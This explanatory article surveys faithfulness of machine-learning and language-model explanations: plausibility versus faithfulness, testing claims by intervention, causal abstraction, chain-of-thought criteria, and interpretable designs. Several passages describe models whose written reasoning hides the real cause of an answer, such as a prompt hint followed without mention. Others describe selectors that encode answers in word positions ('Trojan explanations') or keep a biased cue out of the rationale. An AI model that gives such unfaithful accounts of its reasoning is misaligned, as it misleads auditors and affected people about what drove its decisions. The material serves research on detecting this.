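# Faithfulness of explanations for machine learning models and large language models

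## What a faithful explanation is

In machine learning, the faithfulness of an explanation is how accurately it represents the process by which a model reached its output. Suppose a bank's software rejects a loan application and gives the applicant's low income as the reason. This explanation is faithful if income did bring the score below the bank's threshold. It is unfaithful, however sensible it sounds, if the score fell because of the applicant's postcode and income played no part. Faithfulness is studied in explainable AI, the branch of research that tries to make the behaviour of such systems understandable to people. It has become a more pressing concern now that language models write fluent explanations of their own answers on request.

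### Models, activations and written reasoning

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. It takes an input (a loan application, a photograph, a question) and returns an output (a decision, a label, a paragraph). Most of today's models are neural networks, which consist of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, combines them using adjustable strengths called weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. During training, an algorithm runs the network on many examples and adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. After training, the weights usually stay fixed, but the numbers passed between layers change with each input. Researchers call these numbers activations, which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces as the long lists of numbers between the words that enter a language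 model and the words that come out.

Anyone with a copy of a model can print its activations, but they are hard to interpret because large models have billions of weights and a single activation rarely corresponds to anything a person has a name for. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses the term "black box" both for functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and for functions that their owners keep secret. Many commercial language models are black boxes in both senses.

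A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives the example of a school problem in which John has five apples and gives two to Jane. The model writes that John starts with five and that 5 − 2 = 3, then answers "3". Reasoning models are language models trained to write such text, often at length, before answering. Because the written steps feed back into the model, they can affect the answer. But the activations also carry information forward, and some of it may never appear in the text, so a chain of thought can be part of the computation and still describe it poorly.

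### Forms of explanation

Agarwal and colleagues also imagine a model that predicts from a review whether the customer will buy the product. For the review "The product was expensive but of high quality and very useful", the model predicts a purchase. This example is enough to show the main forms an explanation can take.

A feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to the output. For a text of *n* tokens, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) represents the attribution as a list of numbers (*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ), where *a*ᵢ estimates the importance of the *i*-th token to the prediction. In the review, "useful" might get 0.5, "quality" 0.4 and "expensive" −0.3, with the other words near zero. A rationale is a part of the input offered as the basis for the decision, here perhaps the phrase "high quality and very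 useful". A concept-based explanation uses ideas that a person would recognise, which need not appear as words in the input. For this review, one such explanation would be that satisfaction with the product outweighed concern about its price.

A self-explanation is any account that a language model gives, in words, of its own output. Chain of thought is one kind. A model can also explain its answer afterward, list the words it presents as decisive, or describe what would have changed the answer. For example, a model that predicts a purchase from a product review might state that it would have predicted no purchase if the review had called the product "expensive and not very useful". The altered review is a counterfactual input, which is the same input with one thing changed. Anyone with access to the model can submit it and check whether the prediction changes.

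An explanation can also be a program, meaning rules or code that a computer can run. A very small program for the review model would predict a purchase whenever the review praises the product's usefulness, and no purchase otherwise. Unlike a highlighted phrase, the program gives definite predictions for other reviews, which someone can compare with the model's own.

Some explanations are part of the model. A short decision tree that sorts loan applicants first by income and then by existing debts is its own explanation, because the model reaches its decision by following the branches. Other explanations, usually called "post hoc", come from an explainer, a separate procedure that explains an existing model. Rudin describes the typical explainer as a second model that imitates most of the first one's behaviour, and argues that people who make high-stakes decisions should use models that need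 no explainer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against accepting this argument uncritically. They consider "inherently interpretable" a claim about a model that needs the same checking as any explainer's output.

Attention, a component of many language models, computes a weight for each position in the text. Some researchers treated these weights as a ready-made explanation. *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, by Wiegreffe and Pinter, shows why that can mislead. Earlier layers have already mixed the words together, so the numbers at the position of "movie" may come 80% from "movie" and 20% from "the" and "good". A high attention weight at that position is then partly a weight on "the" and "good" as well.

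Self-explanations do not fit neatly into either group. Because the same network writes the answer and the explanation, it can seem to have direct access to how it reached the answer, but ordinary training does not require the explanation to report that process. *From Plausible to Actionable*, a 2026 position paper on self-explanations, raises the further problem that asking for an explanation may itself change the decision. The user may then get an explanation of a different decision from the one they asked about.

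### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg observed that researchers were conflating plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, with faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. Researchers still use different terms for both. Plausibility is often called "persuasiveness" and faithfulness "fidelity", while *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards agency NIST, calls faithfulness "explanation accuracy". The distinction has held up well, and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still organises the evaluation of explanations around it.

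An explanation can be faithful or convincing without being both. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) illustrates this with two extremes. A complete copy of a model's weights would be a perfectly faithful explanation, but nobody would find it convincing because nobody could follow it. If a researcher instead asked people which features they would use to make the prediction and presented their answer as an explanation of the model, readers would find it entirely convincing even though it had nothing to do with the model. Real systems can come close to the second extreme. Jacovi and Goldberg describe explainers that learn to write text from human-written explanations. Such an explainer learns what human explanations sound like, but nothing guarantees that its text matches the model's computation.

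Wiegreffe and Pinter give the example of a forecasting system that predicts rain and explains that the god of thunder is angry. This explanation is faithful if the system really based its prediction on a belief about the god of thunder, even though an explanation citing ocean currents or air pressure would satisfy the listener more. In that case, the system's designer badly needs to hear the faithful explanation.

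When an explanation seems wrong, therefore, the fault may lie in the model or in the explanation. Lyu and colleagues give the example of a sentiment classifier whose prediction is explained by the words "the" and "a", and not by "awesome" and "great". The model may have picked up an accidental pattern in its training data and really rely on "the" and "a", or it may rely on "awesome", in which case the explanation is false. Rereading the explanation can't show which is true, but removing "awesome" from the text and running the model again may help. Researchers call a deliberate change like this to an input, a reasoning text or an internal state an intervention.

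Jacovi and Goldberg use recidivism prediction to show the danger. A model estimates whether a defendant will offend again, and a judge sees the estimate with an explanation and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here. A judge who gets no explanation knows that the grounds are missing, and one who gets a bizarre explanation has reason to set the estimate aside. A plausible but unfaithful explanation gives neither warning, so the judge may give weight in a legal decision to reasons that played no part in the estimate.

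Rudin uses the same setting to show that an explanation can match a model's predictions and still misdescribe how it makes them. Most recidivism models use age and criminal history and do not use race directly. Because both factors correlate with race in the available data, an explainer could reproduce the predictions fairly well with the rule that a person will be arrested "because they are black", even though the model does not use that rule. Rudin holds that ProPublica's journalists made this mistake with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score widely used in US courts. They fitted a simple model to the scores, found that it depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may not depend on race beyond its correlation with the other factors. This objection concerns only what the score uses as inputs. A score that never receives race as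 an input can still make errors that fall more heavily on Black defendants.

Asking readers to rate an explanation measures its plausibility, not its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. Sun treats utility, meaning how much an explanation improves people's decisions, as a third dimension. An explanation can be useful in this sense without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explainer that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight would misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

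The gap between plausible and faithful explanations is a particular worry with language models. Agarwal and colleagues argue that these models' self-explanations are plausible by default, because the models are trained on enormous amounts of human writing and then on human ratings that reward coherent replies. Neither stage of training checks an explanation against the model's activations, and tests of chain of thought have found influences on the answer that the written reasoning leaves out.

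An explanation that leaves out something that influenced the output is incomplete, which is different from being false. If income and postcode both counted against a loan applicant, a note that mentions only income is true but incomplete. Attributions over images are often incomplete too. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog with two maps of the regions that mattered, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. The maps show where in the image the relevant information was, but not what the network did with it.

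Since every explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or for one group of similar inputs but not for another. Later work, including *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), has adopted this view. Rudin starts from the same premise but concludes that if an explainer is wrong a tenth of the time, one can trust neither the explanation nor the black box behind it. Much of the disagreement depends on whether a check can identify the inputs on which an explanation holds. If it can, partial faithfulness is useful; otherwise, Rudin's objection stands. What such a check should measure depends on the formal definition of faithfulness, which researchers have not agreed on.

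### Correct answers and accurate summaries

Faithfulness also does not depend on whether the model's answer is right. Phillips and colleagues separate decision accuracy, which is whether the system's judgment is correct, from explanation accuracy, which is whether the explanation correctly describes how the system reached that judgment. Suppose a model answers "7" to the question about John's apples because it added the two numbers. A faithful explanation would report the addition. Showing 5 − 2 = 3 instead would be unfaithful, even though subtraction is the right method, because the model did not subtract. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human-provided correct answers to grade explanations, because wrong predictions need explaining as much as right ones and such grading rewards explanations that describe what the model should have done.

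"Faithful" has a second meaning, which regularly causes confusion. In work on summarisation and on hallucination (the invention of facts by language models), a text is faithful when its source supports it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) calls this input faithfulness and distinguishes it from reasoning faithfulness, which is whether the written steps capture the model's internal decision process. For example, a summary of a medical record that invents an allergy lacks input faithfulness, and a checker can establish this from the record and the summary alone. To find out whether the model's stated reason for leaving out a diagnosis was its real one, the checker has to examine or experiment on the model. From here on, "faithfulness" refers only to explanations of how a model reached its output.

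### Who needs faithful explanations

People who build models need faithful explanations to repair the right fault. If the rain forecaster relies on the god of thunder but the explanation cites air pressure, its designer will leave the fault in place. Auditors and regulators need them to check whether a system relies on something it should not. Lyu and colleagues note that someone can use an unfaithful explanation to hide a model's dependence on race or gender. People affected by a decision also need faithful explanations. An applicant who gets a false reason for a refused loan may spend a year correcting the wrong thing, and has no good basis for an appeal. Phillips and colleagues point to laws that require information about the reasoning behind decisions, including the US Fair Credit Reporting Act and Article 13 of the EU's data protection regulation, and warn that an inaccurate explanation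 in court could lead to a miscarriage of justice.

Unfaithful explanations can also mislead professionals who act on a model's advice. Agarwal and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy, with an explanation that attributes the prediction to white blood cell count and serotonin levels. The physician finds this medically sensible and accepts the prediction, but the model actually relied on the number of days since the last visit and the weekday of the appointment. A faithful explanation would have looked absurd to the physician, who would have rejected the prediction.

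Not everyone who asks for an explanation needs a faithful one. If a student asks why 5! equals 120, the best explanation is that 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, even if the model retrieved the number from memory. The student wants to understand factorials, not how the model produced its answer.

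## Turning an explanation into claims that can be tested

The first step in assessing an explanation is to write down the claims it implies about the model and what result would show each one to be wrong. Researchers often skip this step. Lyu and colleagues found that studies tend to define faithfulness through whichever measurement they use, so their results are inconsistent and hard to compare. They advise evaluators to define faithfulness in advance and to state the assumptions behind each test.

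### Four claims in one sentence

The explanation "The loan was refused because income was low" can mean that income influenced the decision, that low income was enough by itself for a refusal, or that nothing else mattered. It also leaves open how income combined with any other factors. Each of these claims needs its own test, because some can be true while others are false.

Suppose the bank's software gives one point for every £1,000 of annual income, subtracts ten points if the postcode is on a certain list, and approves scores of 40 or more. An applicant with an income of £35,000 and a listed postcode scores 25 and gets a refusal. An assessor who cannot see this rule can still submit altered applications:

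| Income | Postcode | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| £35,000 | listed | 25 | refusal |
| £50,000 | listed | 40 | approval |
| £45,000 | listed | 35 | refusal |
| £35,000 | unlisted | 35 | refusal |
| £45,000 | unlisted | 45 | approval |

To test whether income mattered, the assessor raises it and keeps the postcode fixed. At £50,000 the software approves the loan, so income did matter. Raising it only to £45,000 would not have changed the refusal and would have suggested that income didn't matter, so the claim has to specify how large a change should make a difference. A second cause can also hide the effect of the first. If another rule rejected everyone with an unpaid debt, and this applicant had one, no increase in income would change the decision, even though the low income was enough to cause a refusal by itself.

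To test whether low income was enough by itself, the assessor keeps income at £35,000 and improves everything else. The model still refuses the application when the postcode is unlisted, so low income was enough.

In the same result, a better postcode raised the score by ten points but did not reverse the refusal. "Nothing else mattered" is therefore true of this applicant's refusal but false of the score. It would also mislead the applicant, who needs £50,000 at the present address but only £40,000 at an unlisted one, so that at £45,000 the postcode settles the decision. The written claim should specify the output it concerns (the decision or the score) and the range of applications it covers.

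Testing how the factors combine means changing them together. In this example, £10,000 more income adds ten points, an unlisted postcode adds ten, and both changes together add twenty. If the software ignored postcodes for incomes above £40,000, the extra income alone would add twenty points and an unlisted postcode would add nothing more. A list of the factors that mattered would be the same in both cases.

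The same approach works for written reasoning. *Position* (2026) uses the factors that a chain of thought presented as decisive to build an altered prompt, then checks whether the model behaves as the reasoning implied. For some software the check can be exact. *Why Not?* (2026) studies mission-planning programs that explain why a plan leaves out a task. The constraints cited in the explanation must together rule out the task, and removing any one of them must make the task possible again. A program can verify both conditions because the planner's constraints are written down. Neural networks have no such list, so their assessors have to rely on assumptions.

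### Assumptions behind common tests

Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions behind the tests researchers were using. One, the model assumption, is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. To test an explainer under this assumption, a researcher can train a second model to copy the first one's outputs and run the explainer on both. The explainer fails if the explanations differ. If an explanation can be used to make predictions, as a list of rules can, the researcher can also measure how often those predictions match the model's.

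The weak half of this assumption is that the same predictions imply the same reasoning. Lyu and colleagues point out that different sorting algorithms return identical lists by different methods, so a faithful explainer should describe them differently. The first test would wrongly fail an explainer that did so. The second test can only rule explanations out, because rules that predict all the right outputs may still work differently from the model. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about LIME, a popular explainer that fits a simple model to the original's outputs around a single input. LIME gives the same explanation for any two models that behave identically, whatever happens inside them.

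The prediction assumption is that, on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. To apply it, a researcher changes an input slightly, confirms that the output stays the same, and checks whether the explanation does too. Lyu and colleagues object that a model could label two nearly identical photographs "cat" by using body shape in one and ear shape in the other, in which case a changed explanation would be correct. The test is also hard to apply to text, because nobody knows in advance whether a model treats two synonyms as similar. Lyu and colleagues do not recommend it as a test of faithfulness, though stable explanations are easier for people to understand.

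The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. It supports deletion tests, in which removing the words with the highest attribution scores should change the output and removing those with the lowest should not. But words interact, as in "not bad", where the effect of "not" depends on "bad". Deletion can also leave a sentence so odd that the output changes for that reason alone. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse the linearity assumption but report that others rely on it.

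Lyu and colleagues add that many of these tests check only necessary conditions for faithfulness, so an explanation that passes one may still fail another. Failing a valid test does show that the explanation is unfaithful in that respect.

Jacovi and Goldberg's rules against using people's ratings or correct answers apply to all of these tests. In the loan example, an assessor should compare the explanation with what the software did, and not mark it down because a fair lender would ignore postcodes or because the applicant deserved the loan. People can still take part by guessing the model's output from the input and the explanation, as long as the researcher scores their guesses against that output. Lyu and colleagues warn that even then, participants find it hard to set aside their own view of the right answer.

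### Degrees of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg argue, partly on practical grounds, that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. For any explanation method, a long enough search will find an input on which the explanation differs from the model's reasoning. If one such counterexample were enough to reject a method, every method would be rejected, and the test could not help anyone choose between them.

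The loan example shows the value of measuring faithfulness separately for different groups of inputs. The explanation "income alone determines the decision" is accurate for applicants who earn less than £40,000, whom the software always rejects, and for those who earn £50,000 or more, whom it always approves. For applicants in between, the postcode determines the decision. Reporting this income range tells users when to distrust the explanation, which a single average score would not do.

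### Explanations as simplified causal models

An explanation that people can follow has to be much simpler than the network's weights. Causal abstraction theory defines when such a simplified explanation is still true. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect on the output as making the corresponding change inside the network. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) equates faithfulness with causal abstraction, so an explanation is faithful if it is a correct simplified causal model of the network's computation.

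Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate the definition with a network that correctly adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. The test has three steps:

1. Write the hypothesis as an algorithm. Here, the algorithm computes *S* = *x* + *y* and then adds *z*.
2. Propose where the network stores each variable. For example, the activations at some location *L* might hold *S*.
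3. Run the algorithm and the network on two inputs. In each, replace the value from the first run (*S* or the activations at *L*) with the value from the second, and compare the outputs.

This replacement is called an interchange intervention. For example, the algorithm normally returns 6 for the input (1, 2, 3). If *S* is replaced by its value from the input (4, 5, 6), which is 4 + 5 = 9, the algorithm returns 9 + 3 = 12. If the network also returns 12 after the swap at *L*, the result supports the hypothesis. If it still returns 6, the swap had no effect, and if it returns 15, *L* probably carries the sum of all three numbers.

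But one match is weak evidence. With these inputs the network would also return 12 if *L* held *y* + *z*, because 1 + 5 + 6 = 12. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* separates the two hypotheses by using (1, 3, 5) and (4, 5, 6), for which the swap gives 4 + 5 + 5 = 14 if *L* holds *x* + *y* and 12 if it holds *y* + *z*. Geiger and colleagues require the network and the algorithm to agree on every pair of inputs, which for digits from 0 to 9 means a million ordered pairs. They also require a similar test for the location that holds *z*.

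Partial agreement gives a measure of degree called interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = (swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output) ÷ (swaps tested)

A network that matches the algorithm on 900 of 1,000 swaps scores 0.9. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues treat this measure as one of several options. The evaluator chooses how to compare outputs, which interventions to test and how to combine the results, and the right choices depend on the use. For example, safety may require perfect agreement on some inputs but not others.

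Even on this simple task, a real network may not fully match the hypothesis. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, until it added three numbers perfectly. Up to layer 4 it held the numbers separately, and by layer 11 it had the full sum. Between those layers, "*x* + *y* first" matched better than the other orders of addition but was only partly accurate. A hypothesis with a single variable for the whole sum scored perfectly at every layer because it did not specify an order of addition. A high score therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports how specific the explanation is.

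Evaluators must also restrict how they match an algorithm's variables to a network's activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that if the matching function can be arbitrarily complex, then under reasonable assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm. They obtained 100% interchange intervention accuracy on a language task from networks with random weights. Most researchers allow only linear functions, which prevents this result but relies on the assumption that networks store information linearly. A causal explanation should state that assumption along with the algorithm.

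### Four criteria for written reasoning

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the causal definition to chain of thought and divides that definition into four criteria. In its example, a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with shorter sides of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that the third side is 13 cm, adds the three lengths and answers 30 cm.

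The first criterion, causal relevance, requires each written step to affect the answer. A step fails if replacing it with its negation leaves the answer unchanged. The second, causal dependence, requires the conclusion to come from the written reasoning. Suppose the prompt contains the false hint "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", and the model copies the total into its last step without mentioning the hint. The answer comes from the hint, although it appears to come from the written steps. Completeness requires the reasoning to disclose every critical cause, though not every internal computation. Soundness requires the reasoning to follow proper standards, such as those of logic or law.

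Soundness does not belong on this list. If a model adds 5, 12 and 13 incorrectly, gets 32 and writes down exactly what it did, it has reasoned badly but described its reasoning faithfully. Barez and colleagues contradict themselves when they accept that soundness is "not a strict requirement", because a model can reason incorrectly, but call all four criteria "jointly necessary". They include soundness because sound, understandable reasoning gives people more useful signals. That is a good reason to want better models, but a description of an existing model can be faithful even if the model's reasoning is unsound. Requiring soundness would also make the test depend on whether answers are correct, which violates Jacovi and Goldberg's rule.

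An unsound step can still help reveal that an explanation is incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates the third side as 16 cm and later adds 13 cm without mentioning the change. The second value is correct, so it must have come from computation that the text leaves out. But relevance and completeness already cover this failure. *Why Not?* uses "soundness" differently, to mean that each constraint an explanation cites exists and has the status claimed for it. Every faithful explanation does need to meet that condition.

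### Whether omission makes an explanation unfaithful

Completeness is the most disputed of the four. Suppose a prompt mentions that a professor favours answer B, the model switches to B because of this, and its chain of thought argues for B without mentioning the professor. Researchers disagree about whether this reasoning is unfaithful or only incomplete.

The argument for calling this reasoning unfaithful is that it misleads people who use it to predict or audit the model. Someone who reads it will wrongly expect the model to answer B without the professor's remark. An explanation could also consist entirely of true statements about minor causes and leave out the main one, which an auditor looking for bias needs to find. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) argues that written reasoning can affect the answer while other information travels from the prompt to the answer by a route that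 bypasses it, so showing that the reasoning has an effect does not establish that it accounts for the answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) includes a prompt that warns models against two separate failures, writing what is not their true reasoning and leaving out what is causally important.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue the opposite in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* A language model performs many computations in parallel, and a readable account has to compress them into a single sequence of text. Any such account will leave out some causes, so an omission alone doesn't show that the rest is false. The professor's remark may have changed the written steps, which then changed the answer, in which case the steps were part of the process that produced it. A model could also mention the remark when the remark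 had no influence, and a test that looks only for mentions would wrongly count that as faithful. Zaman and Srivastava worry that developers will train models to recite hints instead of describing what drove their decisions.

The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues do not require explanations to report every computation. Zaman and Srivastava found that models almost never mentioned some types of hint, however many attempts they had, and do not attribute this to compression. The remaining dispute is largely about which claim an explanation makes. Omitting an important factor makes an explanation false if it claims to name all the important factors, but not if it claims only that certain factors contributed. Auditors usually need all the important factors, so for them, omitting a factor that would have changed the output should count as a failure. The named factors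 may still have contributed, and an assessor can keep that information by reporting results for both claims.

### Matching claims to tests

A further claim, often taken for granted, is that a model which names the right cause consulted that cause while writing its explanation. The model could instead have guessed. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) argues that a model could pass every behavioural test without using the cause again, so this claim needs evidence from inside the model.

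| Claim | Test | Result that counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| This factor influenced the output | Change the factor and keep the rest fixed | The output stays the same, and no backup cause explains why |
| This factor was enough by itself | Keep the factor and vary the rest | The output changes |
| No other important factor was involved | Change factors that the explanation omits | The output changes |
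| The factors combined in this way | Change several together and predict the result | The output differs from the prediction |
| This written step contributed to the answer | Alter or remove the step and let the model continue | The answer stays the same, and no backup route explains why |
| The model computed this intermediate value | Swap the matching activations between two runs | The network and the algorithm give different outputs |
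| The explanation holds for other inputs | Use it to predict the model's outputs on new inputs | The predictions are no better than without it |
| The model used the cause when writing its explanation | Keep the answer fixed and intervene on the cause's internal representation during the explanation | The explanation stays the same |

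## Building models whose explanations are part of the computation

A developer can design a model to generate an explanation as a step in computing its output, instead of testing an explanation after the model is built. Some of the explanation's claims are then true by construction. For example, if a classifier receives only three words of a review, it cannot use the others. But each design guarantees less than full faithfulness, and a model can satisfy the guarantee while relying on information that its explanation does not show.

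### Additive models and rule lists

The simplest designs are models that a person can read in full. A generalized additive model applies a separate function to each input feature and adds the results:

*F*(*x*) = *f*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

The bank's software in the loan example has this form, with one function for income, another for the postcode, and *f*₀ equal to zero. Most additive models learn their functions from data, and anyone can plot these functions as curves. A sparse additive model uses only a few features, so a reader can check every curve.

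The contributions always add up to the score, and changing one feature changes only its own term. An assessor can therefore work out the effect of any change without running the model. However, no feature can alter the effect of another. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, describe later versions that add functions of pairs of features. These can represent interactions, but they leave a lot to check, since 20 features form 190 pairs. Additive models work well when each feature means something by itself, as income does, and badly on the pixels of a photograph.

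A rule list is a series of if-then rules that the model tries in order. Rudin gives an example that a program called CORELS learned from criminal records in Florida. It predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
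3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The rule that applies is the one that produced the prediction, but quoting it alone can mislead. For a 19-year-old man with five prior offences, the first rule applies because of his age and sex. Someone with the whole list can see that if he were 40, the third rule would give the same prediction. The explanation "because he is a young man" correctly describes how the list reached its prediction, but it is false if it means that an older man with the same record would fare better.

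### Rudin's argument and the reply

Rudin argues for using models like these in high-stakes decisions partly because they can be about as accurate as complex ones. The three-rule list is about as accurate as COMPAS on the same data. More generally, Rudin holds that complex models are rarely significantly more accurate when the data consist of meaningful features, such as age and criminal record. Many different models usually fit such data about equally well, and a large set of good models is likely to include a simple one.

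Simple models also make errors in the data easier to catch. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If clerks enter 1% of them wrongly, about 73% of forms contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), and a defendant who cannot see the formula cannot tell whether the mistake affected the score. Anyone can check a model with three rules by hand. Rudin accepts that interpretable models take more work to develop, because finding the best short list of rules is a hard search problem and choosing good features takes expertise.

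This argument is strongest for tables of meaningful features. For images and text, developers usually keep a large neural network and make only part of it readable, which makes it less clear what "interpretable" means. Jacovi and Goldberg's reply, that the label "interpretable" itself needs testing, therefore matters most for image and text models. The designs that follow support this view, since each provides a real guarantee that people can easily mistake for a larger one.

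### Selecting words before predicting

A select-then-predict model divides the work between two networks. A selector reads the whole text and chooses some of its words, and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone:

*h* = selector(*x*), *ŷ* = predictor(*h* ⊙ *x*)

Here *x* is the text, *h* is a mask that marks each chosen word 1 and every other word 0, and ⊙ removes the words marked 0. The chosen words are the rationale.

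Early versions trained both networks together, which gave unstable results because choosing a word is all-or-nothing. FRESH, the method that Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, trains them separately:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the full texts and score how important each word is to it, for example by its attention weights.
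2. Keep the highest-scoring words in each text and discard the rest.
3. Train a new classifier on the shortened texts only.

The importance scores do not have to be faithful to the first classifier, because the rationale explains the new one. FRESH guarantees that the new classifier received no words from the text except the rationale. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that this does not explain why the method chose those words or how the classifier used them.

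The loss in accuracy depends on the task. The table gives F1 scores (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) for a classifier that reads the whole input and for the best version of FRESH.

| Task | Share of text kept | Full text | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Topics of news items | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Findings of clinical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 |
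| Sentiment of film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Reading comprehension | 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 |

The loss is largest for single sentences, which average 17 words, so FRESH keeps only three or four words of each. The film reviews average 728 words, so keeping 30% still leaves about 218.

A rationale can mislead even when the guarantee holds, because the selector processes the whole text and can predict the answer before choosing words. For example, a trained selector might pick the first two words of a review when it predicts a purchase and the last two when it does not. From the review "The product was expensive but of high quality and very useful", it would pick "The product", and the predictor could predict a purchase from the position of those words, whatever they mean. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, call this a Trojan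 explanation. The rationale contains everything the predictor received, but a reader will misunderstand how it led to the prediction.

To see whether real selections carry such signals, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another classifier to predict the models' decisions from the mask alone, without any words. On film reviews, where guessing gives 50%, it scored 69% for a model whose two parts were trained together and 54% for FRESH. On news items with four topics, where guessing gives 25%, it scored 41% and 35%. They then predicted the decisions using only the length of the selected text and its counts of capital letters and certain punctuation marks. For news items, this was correct 47% of the time for the jointly trained model and 43% for FRESH, compared with 41% when the counts came from the full text.

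These results show that the selections carried usable information besides the meaning of the words. As Jacovi and Goldberg say, the results do not prove that the predictors used it. Some of this information may also have a harmless source, since a mask reveals the text's length, which may correlate with certain labels.

Even without using a code, a selector can leave the real reason for an answer out of the rationale. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a reviewer who found a film about the history of Iran interesting but was disappointed that it was so short. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, but its training also rewarded rationales that look like those people write, so it passes only "disappointed" to the predictor, which answers "negative". Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would make the system's answer positive, yet an auditor looking for bias would find nothing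 wrong with the rationale. The rationale includes every word the predictor used, but not every word that affected the system's answer. Changing words outside the rationale and rerunning both the selector and the predictor can test for this.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order, so that the predictor first decides from the full text. The selector then looks for words that support the decision, and the system checks that the predictor gives the same answer from those words alone. This keeps the original model's accuracy. It guarantees only that the selected words are enough to produce the answer, but readers are less likely to think it guarantees more.

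### Self-explaining networks

Other designs explain an output through concepts instead of words. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, start from a weighted sum and let neural networks compute both the concepts and their weights:

*f*(*x*) = *θ*₁(*x*)*h*₁(*x*) + … + *θ*ₖ(*x*)*h*ₖ(*x*)

Here *h*ᵢ(*x*) is how strongly concept *i* is present in the input, and *θ*ᵢ(*x*) is the concept's weight for that input. If two concepts have strengths 0.8 and 0.5 and weights 2 and −1, the output is 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1. Training penalises weights that change sharply between similar inputs, so that near any one input the network behaves roughly like a weighted sum with fixed weights.

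The products always add up to the output, but the equation does not require the concepts to be meaningful. A network could satisfy it with a single "concept" that always equals 1 and a weight computed by any black box. The training penalties discourage such extremes but still allow milder versions.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested whether a self-explaining network trained on knee x-rays had learned the concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs. They trained probes, small models that predict a property from a network's activations. Their average error was 0.68, the same as for an ordinary network. A model trained on the radiologists' concepts had an error of about 0.53.

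### Concept bottleneck models

In a concept bottleneck model, people choose the concepts in advance and label them in the training data. One part of the model, *g*, predicts the concepts from the input, and a second part, *f*, predicts the output from those concepts alone:

*ĉ* = *g*(*x*), *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*)

Suppose a model grades arthritis from 0 to 3 using three concepts, and *f* is a weighted sum plus a constant of 0.1. For one x-ray it computes:

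| Concept | Predicted score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowed joint space | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Bone spur | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Calcification | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The grade is 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.9. A radiologist sees that the "bone spur" is a flaw in the image and changes the bone spur score to 0. The model recomputes the grade as 1.0.

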